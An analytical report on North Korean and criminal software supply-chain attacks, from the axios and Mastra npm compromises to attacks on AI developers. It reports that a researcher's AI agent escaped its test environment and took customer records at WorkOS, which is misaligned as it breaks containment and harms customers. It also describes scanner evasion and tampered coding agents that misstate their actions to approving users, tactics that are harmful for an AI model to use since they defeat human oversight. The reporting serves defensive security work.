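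The September attack was the most conspicuous. According to The Hacker News' *Amazon Links Debug and Chalk npm Hijack to North Korea’s Sapphire Sleet* (2026), the attackers lured a maintainer to a website with an address resembling npm's. They put a script that drains cryptocurrency wallets into at least 18 packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. AWS cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that within two hours the attack affected roughly one in ten cloud environments, the rented computing systems that companies run their software on. The first reports did not name a culprit, and for ten months the attack looked like the work of unidentified cryptocurrency thieves.

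The typo-crypto attack was much smaller. The hackers added a file disguised as another well-known package, core-js. The file did nothing until it received an input beginning with a particular string of digits, then downloaded more malware. AWS saw few downloads and thinks the group was testing its methods.

Amazon's study of the servers and techniques used against axios led it to a web domain registered in 2025 and to the typo-crypto file, which is a fairly specific link between typo-crypto and axios. For all four compromises, Amazon also cites reused code and similar methods, such as install scripts, and it has "medium" confidence in the attribution.

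The case is weaker for the September attack on debug and chalk. The servers and files that AWS lists as evidence all belong to the typo-crypto attack, so outsiders can't check what code AWS found in both attacks. Shared methods prove little by themselves because other criminals use them too. In the weeks before the axios attack, a group Google calls UNC6780 had poisoned several other open-source projects to steal credentials. The September attack also differed from the axios one, because its script tried to steal cryptocurrency directly while the axios backdoor waited for commands. Typo-crypto doesn't fully fit the pattern either, since AWS says its file ran when it received a certain input and not on installation.

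Some coverage left out this uncertainty. The Record's *North Korean hackers behind major open-source supply chain attacks, Amazon says* reports that Amazon said the group "was responsible" for all four, whereas SC Media's *Amazon attributes axios, debug, chalk NPM attacks to DPRK’s Sapphire Sleet* describes the attribution as medium-confidence. In August, AWS issued a correction clarifying that the hackers had deceived a maintainer in the debug, chalk and axios cases specifically. This leaves unexplained how they got their file into typo-crypto.

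### Mastra, a framework for building AI agents

The group's next known target was Mastra, a set of packages for building AI applications and agents. Its central package had more than 918,000 weekly downloads, far fewer than axios, but nearly everyone installing it was developing AI software.

This attack also started with a conversation. According to Mastra's incident report, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), the hackers used the account of a current employee, who had received a message from a hijacked LinkedIn account, joined a call and clicked on a suspicious link. Early reports had wrongly attributed the account to a former contributor whose access nobody had revoked. Maintainers of other well-known packages had received similar messages.

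Mastra required its maintainers to use MFA, but it had left on a setting that let a saved token publish packages without MFA. It later called this a mistake. Such tokens let automated systems publish when nobody is present to enter a code, so someone who steals a token can also publish without one.

The hackers prepared the attack much as they had prepared the one on axios. On the morning of June 16, 2026, they published easy-day-js, a harmless copy of dayjs, a date library with 57 million downloads a week. At 01:01 UTC on June 17 they released version 1.11.22, which had a malicious install script. Minutes later they began publishing new versions of Mastra's packages, each with easy-day-js added as a dependency. The manifests specified version 1.11.21 or later, so npm installed 1.11.22, but a programmer who checked 1.11.21 would have found it clean.

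Reports differ on the size of the attack. The Hacker News reports 145 packages in 88 minutes. JFrog, which makes tools for managing software packages, lists 144, including easy-day-js and 143 Mastra packages. Wiz counts 116 in 27 minutes, which agrees with Mastra's own figures as summarised in Penligent's *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack, What easy-day-js Did and How to Respond*. The Penligent article also suggests that the totals differ because researchers counted different things at different times.

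Socket says its automatic scanner flagged easy-day-js within six minutes. If so, Socket had identified the malware by about 01:07, some five minutes before the first poisoned package appeared, according to Mastra's timeline. Socket's customers were safe, but npm kept accepting and distributing the poisoned packages. Mastra learned of the attack at about 03:45 and finished withdrawing the packages or marking them as unsafe at 06:57.

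### What the Mastra malware was looking for

The malware checked the Chrome, Edge and Brave browsers for 166 cryptocurrency wallet extensions, add-ons that people use to hold and spend cryptocurrency. It also collected lists of installed and running programs and, like the 3CX malware, the browsing history.

JFrog found that the code it recovered only recorded which of those wallets were present, although early reports said that the malware stole the data stored in them. The code contained nothing to copy wallet files, browser passwords or cookies. But the malware regularly checked the hackers' server for commands and could run any program they sent, so they could add a tool for stealing wallets once they had found some.

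Microsoft (2026) saw the hackers take this second step on high-value targets. They installed another backdoor from separate servers, then set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore the main Windows system folder and installed a service that gave them the highest level of control each time the computer started. Microsoft does not say who these victims were or how many there were.

It is less clear whether the hackers wanted the keys to AI services, which let a program use a company's AI models and bill the key's owner. Socket thought the attackers were "likely aiming" for these keys and for cloud credentials, because both are common wherever people install Mastra. In *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack*, Likhith (2026) advised anyone who had installed a Mastra package that day to treat their systems as compromised, which would include any keys on them.

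The malware offers little evidence for Socket's guess. AI-service keys are not on Microsoft's list of what it collected, and JFrog mentions them only among the credentials that victims should replace. The keys were within the hackers' reach, and an operator could have taken them by hand, but the code that researchers recovered targets only cryptocurrency. The hackers may have chosen Mastra because its developers often own cryptocurrency, or simply because its maintainer was the one who fell for their lure.

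Two days after the attack, Microsoft attributed it to Sapphire Sleet with high confidence, citing the servers and the hackers' behaviour on infected machines. It had seen the second backdoor and its servers in the group's earlier campaigns. Google's account of the axios malware also supports the attribution, because on Windows both backdoors create a hidden startup file with the same name and register it under the same false label, as a Microsoft update. Google had published those details in March, so an imitator could have copied them, but using the group's own servers would have been much harder.

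Kirill Boychenko of Socket said the attack looked more like the one on axios than the fake job tests that North Korean hackers are better known for. In both attacks, the hackers imitated a well-known JavaScript package and released a clean version of the imitation before a malicious one.

Other attacks on open-source code in 2026 included the PolinRider campaign, which became public around March, and the August compromise of arrayref, a small library for the Rust programming language. Rust programmers use a separate registry, so security changes to npm do not protect them.

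### Wider reach, less time

Poisoning packages let the hackers reach far more computers, but they gave up control over who received their code and had much less time before somebody noticed.

| Case | Who received the malicious code or commands | Time until exposure or removal | When the hackers chose their victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3CX | Customers who installed the update | 16 days | After infection |
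| JumpCloud | Fewer than ten devices | About a week | Before the attack |
| Safe{Wallet} | All visitors, though it acted on only two wallets | About two days | Before the attack |
| axios | Anyone whose computer fetched the newest version | About three hours | After infection |
| Mastra | Anyone whose computer fetched the newest version | Nearly six hours | After infection |

In 2023, the 3CX hackers had also chosen their victims after infection, but they chose among the customers of one telephone company, and their malware could wait one to four weeks before doing anything. The axios malware had to act at once because most of the computers that would ever install it would do so within three hours.

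Poisoned packages are caught quickly largely because package registries are public. Several security companies scan new versions as they appear, hoping to be the first to find something. By contrast, no outsider could have checked the commands that JumpCloud was sending to its customers' laptops.

Removing a package from npm stops new infections but does not clean the computers that have already installed it. The Mastra malware copied itself to another folder, under a name that looked like part of a programmer's normal tools, and set itself to start whenever the user logged in, so it kept running after the package was deleted. JFrog found that on a Mac, even stopping the malware could trigger it to install itself permanently if it hadn't already. A company that learned of the attack the next morning could still have had hackers on its machines, though it would have known where to look for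 the malware.

Quick discovery also depends on the code looking suspicious when it is published. The typo-crypto file, which stayed dormant and had few users, apparently went unreported for about a year, until Amazon found it while investigating axios. AWS reports that attackers in general are learning to hide better. Some split a malicious program among several packages, each of which looks harmless by itself. Some write code that runs only when it finds signs of a real programmer's computer, such as a plausible user name and a history of opened files, so that it does not run on a scanner's test machine. Others publish a clean package that fetches instructions from elsewhere, then change those instructions months later.

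AWS also describes a method that doesn't require breaking into an account. AI coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register one of those names and wait for someone to install the package. AWS does not attribute any of these newer methods specifically to Sapphire Sleet.

### The money

There is no public total for the cryptocurrency stolen through these packages. Google, Microsoft and Amazon describe the group as financially motivated, but their reports on the attacks do not name anyone who lost money or give an amount. Of the attacks whose code researchers have described, only the one on debug and chalk was designed to steal cryptocurrency directly.

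Thefts would be hard to trace back to a package. Larsen and colleagues warned after the axios attack that hundreds of thousands of stolen passwords and keys could be in circulation, including those taken by UNC6780, and that cryptocurrency thefts might follow. A hacker who uses one of those keys months later looks like any other intruder with a valid login. United Nations investigators took nine months to link the JumpCloud intrusion to any thefts, even though it had affected fewer than five organisations.

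## How often the supplier route leads to theft

Investigators have publicly linked four thefts, worth about $1.96 billion in total, to North Korean break-ins at software suppliers. Bybit lost about three-quarters of that sum, and DMM Bitcoin lost most of the rest. United Nations investigators traced the other two thefts to the JumpCloud break-in, but outsiders can't check that link.

| Supplier | Users | Customers the hackers are known to have pursued | First access to discovery | Money known to be taken |
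|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading Technologies | 97 people downloaded the altered X_TRADER | 3CX; four other organisations had infections | At least 17 months | None |
| 3CX | More than 600,000 organisations | Fewer than ten machines in Kaspersky's data | Nearly a year | None |
| JumpCloud | More than 200,000 organisations | Fewer than five | Three days to the first alert, 15 to finding the harm | $147.5 million, according to the UN panel |
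| Ginco | Not known | DMM Bitcoin | About two months | $308 million |
| Safe{Wallet} | Everyone who used the website | Bybit | 17 days | About $1.5 billion |
| axios | 240,000 packages and 17 million code repositories | No published count | About 40 minutes after release | None |
| Mastra | 918,000 downloads a week | Some "high-value targets" | Six minutes after release | None |

The times are not strictly comparable. For 3CX, the time is counted from April 2022, when the employee downloaded X_TRADER, according to CRN's *'First' Cyberattack Of Its Kind*. For axios and Mastra, it is counted from the release of the poisoned packages, because nobody has published when the hackers got into the maintainers' computers. At Safe and Ginco, nobody is known to have caught the hackers before they stole the money.

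The hackers had the longest access at Trading Technologies and 3CX, where no theft is known. In all four thefts, they had apparently picked their victims before using the supplier against them. That fits the idea that choosing victims in advance matters more than having long access. But a theft is much easier to trace to a supplier when the hackers used that supplier against only a few customers, so the pattern may partly reflect what investigators could find.

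### A breached supplier is not yet a theft

To steal from a company through its supplier, hackers have to break into the supplier, use that access to reach the company, and then carry out the theft. Press coverage tends to treat these steps as one event. A reader of Schneier on Security complained in April 2023 that a headline about 3CX used the word "MASSIVE" while the article described break-ins at a handful of cryptocurrency companies. The headline fits the number of people who used the program, while the article covered the few the hackers targeted.

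Hackers who breach a supplier usually attack only a minority of its customers. At JumpCloud, they sent commands to at most one customer in 50,000. Bybit, by contrast, was almost certain to be attacked once the hackers controlled Safe's website, because the code they put there was written to act on Bybit's wallet.

An attack may also be said to "reach" a customer when malware runs on the customer's computer, whether or not a hacker ever gives it commands. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) found that the axios attack affected more than twice as many of its customers as any single compromise by TeamPCP, another group that was poisoning packages at the time. But the axios hackers did little afterwards on most of the infected systems. TeamPCP's malware collected credentials and spread by itself, whereas the axios backdoor waited for commands.

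Wiz says the same North Korean group automated some theft of cryptocurrency and cloud credentials in the Mastra attack, though on a smaller scale than TeamPCP. JFrog found no code for stealing wallets in the malware it recovered. Wiz may have seen tools the hackers added later, but it doesn't give enough detail to tell.

Hackers who break into a supplier's customer may still steal no money. As far as Mandiant could tell, UNC4899 stole none from the software company it reached through JumpCloud.

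### Why three out of seven is not a success rate

Known thefts followed the break-ins at three of the seven suppliers in the table. The table includes only breaches that somebody found, investigated and described in public, so 43% is not a reliable estimate of how often a supplier breach ends in theft.

Many victims do not find intruders themselves. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), which covers attacks the company investigated in 2025, victims first learned of the attack from an outside party in 34% of cases and from the attacker in another 14%. A cryptocurrency theft is easy to notice because the money leaves the victim's account on a public ledger. But hackers who enter a supplier, find no customer worth robbing and leave may never be noticed. If there are many such breaches, the true success rate is lower than the table suggests.

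Missing evidence can also hide supplier attacks that did end in theft. Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard time for companies to keep logs, and warns that this is often too short to discover how a patient intruder first got in. If hackers rob a firm using a password they stole through a supplier a year earlier, the theft may not be counted as a supplier attack.

Anonymous victims make it harder to tell how often supplier attacks lead to theft. Cybersecurity Dive reported that JumpCloud declined to identify the affected customers or say what data, if any, the hackers had stolen. If a blockchain investigator had the names of those customers and of the firms that received Gopuram through 3CX, they could check whether those companies lost money in the following year or two.

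Failed attempts appear even less often in public accounts. Phan mentions a phishing campaign against JumpCloud's engineering and development staff in which the company found only one compromised employee, but he doesn't say how many people the hackers approached. The approaches to other package maintainers became public only after the axios attack had drawn attention to the subject. A supplier that turns away a fake recruiter has little reason to announce it, and may not know who the recruiter was.

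Famous cases also distort the picture because a supplier attack is more likely to be recorded as one when the theft is large. A $1.5 billion theft attracts several security firms, the FBI and independent researchers, who together can trace it to a developer's laptop at another company. A $2 million theft seldom gets that much attention.

A single theft can also greatly change the supplier route's share of the total. TRM Labs' figures imply that North Korea had stolen about $5.4 billion by the end of 2025, with the four supplier thefts accounting for 36%. By late October 2026, their share had fallen to 15% of $12.8 billion, mostly because hackers had stolen from Binance directly. Without Bybit, that later share would be about 4%. These percentages are therefore not a reliable guide to how the next large theft will happen.

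### The same hackers without a supplier

In July 2023, Axios described the JumpCloud attack as a departure from North Korea's usual direct attacks on cryptocurrency firms. UNC4899 continued to attack such firms directly. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes how the group stole several million dollars from an unnamed cryptocurrency organisation in 2025, the same year as the Bybit theft. Google attributes the attack to UNC4899 with moderate confidence.

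The hackers persuaded one of the organisation's developers to download an archive, supposedly to collaborate on an open-source project. The developer saved it to a personal device and soon sent it to a work computer over AirDrop, Apple's tool for sharing files between nearby devices, so it never passed through the defences a company puts between its network and the internet. The developer opened the archive in a code editor that had an AI assistant and eventually ran the malicious Python code inside.

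That code started a backdoor disguised as the command-line tool for Kubernetes, which runs a company's programs in containers across many servers. Google thinks the hackers then used the developer's open sessions and saved credentials to enter the organisation's cloud account. They changed the MFA setting on a gateway machine to get through it, and began exploring the Kubernetes system.

Kubernetes groups containers into units called pods, which it creates and replaces automatically. The hackers edited its settings so that each new pod would download a backdoor as it started. They also made the CI/CD system write its access tokens into its logs. One token belonged to a powerful service account for deploying programs, and it let them into a pod that controlled network traffic. That pod ran with few of the usual restrictions, which helped them escape its container and reach other systems.

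The hackers finally reached the program that managed customers' identities and wallet information. They found its database password stored unencrypted in the pod's settings and used it to change the login details of several high-value accounts, including the secrets for generating MFA codes. They then logged in to those accounts and withdrew the money. As at Binance, the victim's own systems made the payments, and Google doesn't report that the hackers stole any private keys.

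This attack began much like the one on Safe, except that this developer worked for the victim. The hackers had to cross the victim's internal systems one at a time, whereas in the Safe attack they could replace a file on the supplier's website and wait for Bybit's executives to open it.

A supplier attack usually includes a direct attack on someone at the supplier. The hackers got into JumpCloud, Ginco, axios and Mastra by deceiving an employee or maintainer, and probably got into Safe the same way. A cryptocurrency firm can train its own staff to refuse strange files, but it still depends on how developers at other companies handle them.

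The amount hackers can steal depends mainly on how much the victim holds and which systems can move it, so the sums stolen do not show which route works better. The direct attack that Google described brought in several million dollars, far less than the Bybit theft, but the direct attack on Binance brought in $6.3 billion.

### Suppliers' share of all intrusions

The same Google Cloud report also covers intrusions by other kinds of attackers. Of all the cases in the report from the second half of 2025, 21% began with a compromised relationship with a trusted third party and 3% with a software supply-chain compromise. Another 21% began with stolen credentials, 17% with voice phishing and 12% with email phishing.

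Much of the 21% would also count as software supply-chain compromises under the broad definition used for the North Korean cases. Google puts poisoned packages in the 3%. The 21% includes attacks that used access tokens from Drift, a sales-chat application that customers had connected to their Salesforce accounts. The hackers could copy those customers' data without altering Drift's program.

Mandiant's incident responders and threat-monitoring service handled the cases in the sample, all of which involved major cloud platforms or software that customers use over the internet. The sample covers several cloud providers, not just Google, but it leaves out companies that hired another investigator, handled the problem themselves or never noticed it. It also provides little evidence about cryptocurrency theft, which was the attackers' aim in only 2% of cases.

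One supplier breach can produce many cases in such a sample. If hackers steal tokens from one application and use them against 30 companies, Mandiant may investigate 30 intrusions that all began with the same breach. The 21% is the share of cases that came through suppliers, so it can rise sharply in a year when no more suppliers than usual are breached.

The sorting also understates the role of suppliers. Google's stolen-credentials category includes a late 2025 attack in which hackers used cloud keys that had probably leaked in a 2022 incident at a password-management provider. It also includes a group of attacks that used logins probably obtained from a breached cloud backup service. These intrusions probably began at a supplier too, but the first thing an investigator saw at the victim was someone logging in.

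Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) attributes 5% of all its 2025 investigations with an identified entry point to third-party compromise, compared with 17% of its cloud investigations. Attackers more often exploited a flaw in the victim's software (32% of the full sample).

| Source and period | What it counts | Share through suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, second half of 2025 | Intrusions involving cloud platforms and online software | 21% third parties, plus 3% software supply chain |
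| Mandiant, 2025 | Cloud compromises it investigated | 17% third parties |
| Mandiant, 2025 | All investigations with an identified entry point | 5% third parties |
| Wiz, first half of 2026 | Significant incidents it highlighted to customers | 25% supply-chain attacks |

Wiz's figure of 25% is the closest 2026 counterpart to Google's 24%, and it rose from about 10% in the previous six months. The total number of incidents grew by 60%, so the number of supply-chain attacks must have roughly quadrupled. However, Wiz was counting events important enough to tell its customers about, which include newly disclosed software flaws, and a poisoned package can count as one event whether it infects ten companies or ten thousand. Wiz's increase is good evidence that attackers poisoned far more software in early 2026, but its figures can't be compared with Google's to measure a trend. North Korea was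 responsible for only some of the increase, as TeamPCP and at least three other operations were active in the same months.

A company can't work out its own chance of being attacked from these shares alone. If suppliers account for 21% of intrusions, the company also needs to know how likely an intrusion is and whether it resembles the companies in the sample.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how a small risk at each supplier can add up. Suppose a firm has n suppliers whose software or access could let an intruder in. Each supplier has a chance b of being breached in a given year, and there is a chance t that the hackers then use the breach to attack this firm.

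The chance that the firm is attacked through any one supplier is b multiplied by t. The chance that this doesn't happen is 1 − bt. If the suppliers are independent of one another, the firm escapes all of them with probability (1 − bt)ⁿ, so its yearly risk is:

1 − (1 − bt)ⁿ

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The firm has 40 suppliers, and each has a 2% chance of a breach in a year.

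| Chance that a breach is turned on this firm (t) | Yearly risk of an attack through a supplier |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.0016% |
| 5% | About 4% |
| 50% | About 33% |
| 100% | About 55% |

The first row uses roughly the share of JumpCloud's customers that the hackers pursued. An ordinary company could reasonably ignore a risk that small. A firm that hackers are looking for belongs much further down the table, although it may use the same 40 suppliers with the same security.

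The firm can also reduce n, its number of suppliers, but the effect is limited. At t = 50%, dropping half the suppliers lowers the yearly risk from 33% to 18%. The firm also can't drop a supplier it doesn't know about, such as Trading Technologies in 3CX's case.

Being a chosen target can also raise b, the yearly chance of a breach at each supplier, because hackers who want a particular firm's money may try its suppliers one after another until they find one they can enter. The formula assumes that hackers breach a supplier first and then look for customers to attack. If targeting raised b from 2% to 5%, with t still at 50%, the firm's risk would be about 64%.

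These are risks of being attacked, and an attack may not end in theft. If one in ten did, the 33% risk in the table would become a yearly risk of theft of about 4%. The firm has most control over the chance that an attack succeeds, because that depends on what an intruder can do after arriving through a supplier.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the formula. Hackers largely make one decision about whether to rob a firm, and it applies to all the firm's suppliers. Suppose hackers are after 100 of 1,000 firms, and t is 50% for those 100 and zero for the others. The average t is then 5%, and the formula gives every firm a risk of about 4%, when the 100 targeted firms face a risk of 33% and the other 900 face none. An industry-wide average would badly understate the risk to the firms with the most to lose.

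Suppliers also share suppliers. Many of the 40 may use axios, keep their files with the same cloud company or manage their laptops through the same service. In the extreme case, all 40 depend on one component and are breached together, with a 2% chance each year. The firm's yearly risk at t = 50% is then only about 2%, compared with 33% for independent suppliers. But when the shared component is breached, about once in 50 years, hackers would have some 20 ways in at once. The average number of ways in per year is 0.4 in both cases.

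Real suppliers fall in between, and a shared component also gives hackers an extra way to breach each of them, so b would rise above 2%. One breach can also lead to another. The X_TRADER breach led to the one at 3CX, and Wiz found that credentials stolen through one poisoned package often helped attackers poison another. A firm that learns of a breach at one supplier should therefore expect a higher risk from the other 39 for some time.

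## What carries over to AI developers

AI developers share many suppliers with cryptocurrency firms, and hackers have already used some of those suppliers to break into AI developers' systems. OpenAI disclosed two such incidents in the spring of 2026, one from the North Korean attack on axios and the other from a criminal group's attack on other packages. In both cases, OpenAI found no evidence that the hackers had obtained customer data or the company's intellectual property, which would include model weights.

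### Axios in the app-signing process

On March 31, 2026, an automated job in OpenAI's process for signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran axios 1.14.1, one of the two poisoned versions. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the job had access to the certificate that identifies ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser and the coding tool Codex as genuine OpenAI software.

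The job also had access to the material OpenAI uses for notarization, a separate check in which Apple scans each new version of a Mac app that a developer submits for malware. By default, macOS blocks downloaded apps that have not passed. A thief with the certificate and the notarization material could have signed malware in OpenAI's name and tried to get it past Apple's scan. The thief would still have needed a way to deliver it, such as a fake download page, because the certificate gives no control over OpenAI's website or updates.

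OpenAI concluded that the hackers had probably not obtained the certificate. It cited when the malware ran, when the job received the certificate and the order of the job's steps, but it published no times, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The conclusion is plausible because the axios backdoor waited for the hackers' orders, and companies often run jobs like this on temporary machines that disappear when the job ends. A hacker might have had only minutes to notice that one of many infected computers was signing OpenAI's apps.

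OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway. It hired an outside forensics firm, released new versions of the apps, and checked that nobody had altered its published software or notarized anything unexpected. On April 10 it told Mac users to update by May 8, when it would revoke the old certificate. It waited because revoking the certificate immediately could have stopped people from installing the existing apps, and it blocked new notarizations in the meantime.

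The company blamed two mistakes in the job's settings. The job identified some of the outside code it used by a floating tag, a version label that the code's owner can move to newer code, instead of a commit hash, a fingerprint that always refers to the same code. It also had no minimum release age, so it accepted a version of axios less than three hours old.

Hackers in 3CX's build environment got the company to sign and deliver their code. The malware at OpenAI ran in a similar position, and a prepared attacker could have tried to change the app before the job signed it. A signed malicious app would have been more useful to the attacker than a stolen certificate, so OpenAI's check of its published software is more reassuring than its judgment about the certificate.

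No public evidence suggests that the hackers targeted OpenAI specifically. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* (2026) reports that Huntress found signs of the attack on 135 machines and Wiz saw the malicious version of Axios run in 3% of affected environments.

### TanStack and two employees' computers

On May 11, 2026, TeamPCP, a criminal group that had been planting malicious code in other packages that spring, attacked TanStack, a set of open-source libraries for building web applications. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the group exploited weaknesses in how the project publishes its packages and released 84 malicious files across 42 of them. More than 170 packages from various publishers were compromised the same day. The malware was a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and it spread using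 credentials it stole.

Malware from the TanStack npm supply-chain attack infected the computers of two OpenAI employees. The attackers used those computers to get into some of the company's internal source-code repositories and took what OpenAI calls "limited credential material" (*Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*, 2026). OpenAI found no sign that they had taken other code or used the credentials afterwards.

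Those repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's apps on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI did not say whether the certificates were among the stolen credentials, but it replaced them and signed all its apps again. Mac users had to update a second time, by June 12.

After the axios incident, OpenAI began phasing in a minimum release age and software that checks where new packages come from. The two computers did not yet have the new settings, which the company says would have prevented the download. OpenAI had published the cause of the axios incident 31 days earlier, but the new protections had not reached every employee who could open repositories containing signing certificates.

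The same attack spread malware through the French AI developer Mistral. Mistral (2026) traced the problem to one developer's device, from which the worm published altered versions of the libraries that customers use to connect their programs to Mistral's models. The JavaScript versions didn't work because they referred to a file that did not exist. The Python version was available for about three hours, and on Linux machines it began collecting credentials as soon as a program loaded the library.

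This was a cascading compromise, with TanStack as the first supplier and Mistral as the next. Mistral said its infrastructure was unaffected, but TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that TeamPCP offered to sell 450 of the company's code repositories for about $25,000. The group said the repositories contained about five gigabytes of code for training, testing and delivering models. Mistral confirmed that the hackers had altered its libraries but did not confirm what data they had.

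### Other suppliers

In November 2025 an attacker copied a dataset from Mixpanel, which measured how people used OpenAI's developer website. The dataset included names, email addresses and approximate locations of some OpenAI users. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that it contained no chats, passwords or API keys. A list of people who build software on OpenAI's models is still useful to someone writing fake job offers. Mixpanel noticed the intruder on November 9 and gave OpenAI the affected data on November 25, so for 16 days OpenAI could not tell who needed a warning.

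A breach at Mercor involved model development more directly. Mercor hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). In March 2026 TeamPCP put malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that an intruder used the malware to access some of its systems from March 24 to 30 and downloaded data. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The worry was that Mercor's files would show how its customers train their models.

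Information from that breach may have helped outsiders gain access to an unreleased model. In April Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding software flaws to release widely. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private chat group were using the model from the day of the announcement. The group, which included someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor, reportedly guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's habits that hackers had stolen from Mercor.

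Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment. According to EM360Tech, the company had no evidence that its own systems were affected. If Bloomberg's account is right, a poisoned library exposed a data firm, and outsiders used the firm's files to help find Mythos, a restricted model. They were able to use the model, but nobody has reported that they copied its weights.

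Hackers reached model weights at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two break-ins by a financially motivated group, the second through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Fireworks said in notices summarised in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) that the attackers reached stored credentials, datasets and "incomplete model weights" for a small set of accounts. The phrase could mean models still in training or only parts of the files, and it is unclear how valuable these models were.

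Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, was one of the affected customers. Its *An update on our recent security incident* traces the breach to an access key Cursor had issued to Fireworks. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) reports that the key opened an archive of past sessions with Cursor's coding agent, mostly from 2025, and that the hackers used API credentials left in some of those records to get into more of Cursor's systems.

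On October 29, the attackers replaced an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that programmers could install from the Cursor editor's marketplace. They put altered copies directly on the servers that deliver downloads, according to a Cursor statement quoted in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). For about 11 hours, people who requested the extension could receive a copy that tried to open their computers to remote control. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, no more than 5,000 users were affected.

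The method resembles the one used at Safe, where the hackers also changed the copy that customers downloaded rather than the source code. Anthropic had not made the altered extension, so it could not have found it by checking its own releases.

Only the axios incident has a public link to North Korea. The others show that the routes work against AI companies and that criminals looking for money already use them.

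### The same routes inside an AI developer

Every kind of trust that the North Korean hackers exploited has a counterpart at an AI developer. Attackers could also exploit the trust that AI developers place in coding agents and in outside firms that supply data or test models.

| What the victim trusts | Closest North Korean case | At an AI developer | What an intruder gains most directly |
|---|---|---|---|
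| A program an employee installs | 3CX | Editor extensions, coding tools and meeting software | Source code and the employee's credentials |
| An identity provider or device agent | JumpCloud | The same services | Employees' logins, or commands on their computers |
| A logged-in cloud session | Safe{Wallet} | Sessions for storage and computing clusters | Whatever that employee can read or change, possibly weights |
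| A page on which people approve actions | Bybit | Code reviews, model releases and requests from AI agents | The power to alter a product or model |
| An open-source package | axios | Libraries in training and serving code | Credentials, customer data, or the power to alter a model |
| A coding agent | Mastra, in part | Agents that read code and run commands | Source code, and the power to alter it |
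| A contractor | Ginco, in part | Data firms, evaluators and model hosts | Training methods, customer data, or use of unreleased models |

Malware on an AI researcher's laptop could give an intruder unpublished training code and logins for the machines that run it. Staff at AI companies also install new tools constantly, which makes it easier to trick them into installing a fake one. The Binance engineer who downloaded malware in June 2026 had been looking for a popular AI coding tool.

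The closest recent incident at an identity provider was much more limited than the one at JumpCloud. In October 2026 an intruder downloaded customer records from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, which sells login systems to software companies. Antipov (2026), in *Компания, которая охраняет вход для OpenAI и Anthropic, сама пустила хакера*, describes WorkOS as guarding the entrance for OpenAI and Anthropic. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) attributes the intrusion to a security researcher's AI agent that had escaped its test environment. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) dates the first access to October 25, five days before the agent took records in bulk and WorkOS noticed.

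A sales tool can't log anyone in to a customer's systems, or run programs on the customer's laptops as the hackers did through JumpCloud. If an AI developer manages the servers that store its model weights through the same service as its laptops, an intruder who controls that service can already reach those servers. Otherwise, the intruder has to find an employee with access to the weights and work from that person's computer.

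Hijacking a logged-in cloud session is the most direct way to steal a model's weights. A thief with a session token like those stolen at Safe, taken from someone allowed to read the weight files, could start copying them. Most employees of an AI developer don't need that permission, and many more need to change training or serving code than need to read the weights.

Programmers at an AI developer usually approve one another's code changes on a web page, which is a less exact counterpart to Bybit's signing page. They assume the page shows the code they are approving, but an intruder who controlled it could show them something else. Unlike Bybit's signers, the programmers could reverse a bad change later, and the altered code would remain in the version history for someone to find. No AI developer has reported such an attack.

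Approving a coding agent's request is closer to blind signing. Before running a command, an agent may ask its user, who sees a line of code or a short description and presses a key to approve it. Someone who does this a hundred times a day will not study each command, and a tampered agent or extension could describe one action and perform another.

Agents also collect secrets as they read settings files and print the results of commands. Passwords can end up in their logs, as happened at Cursor, and a company that guards its password store carefully may still send these logs to a supplier for training. The services behind the agents also hold keys. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that a breach at OpenCode, which makes another coding agent, may have exposed AI-service keys belonging to 1.4% of users. Such a key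 lets a thief run up charges and sometimes read stored data, but it doesn't give access to the AI provider's own systems.

Attackers kept poisoning AI developers' packages in the autumn. In October, someone used a leaked but still-active LiteLLM master key to steal GitHub tokens and publish a malicious Python package, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). Novaknown's *Four Suppliers Shipped Attacks to Customers; Only Optimizely Says How* (2026) reports that in November a Microsoft package for building AI agents, with about 41,000 downloads a week, carried a program that steals credentials.

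A compromised package in serving code, the programs that run a finished model for customers, could give attackers access to both the model's weights and customers' messages. The messages alone are worth stealing. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes attackers who took prompts from three firms that host AI models. A compromised package in training code could have a more lasting effect, because a change to the training process can carry over into every copy of the finished model.

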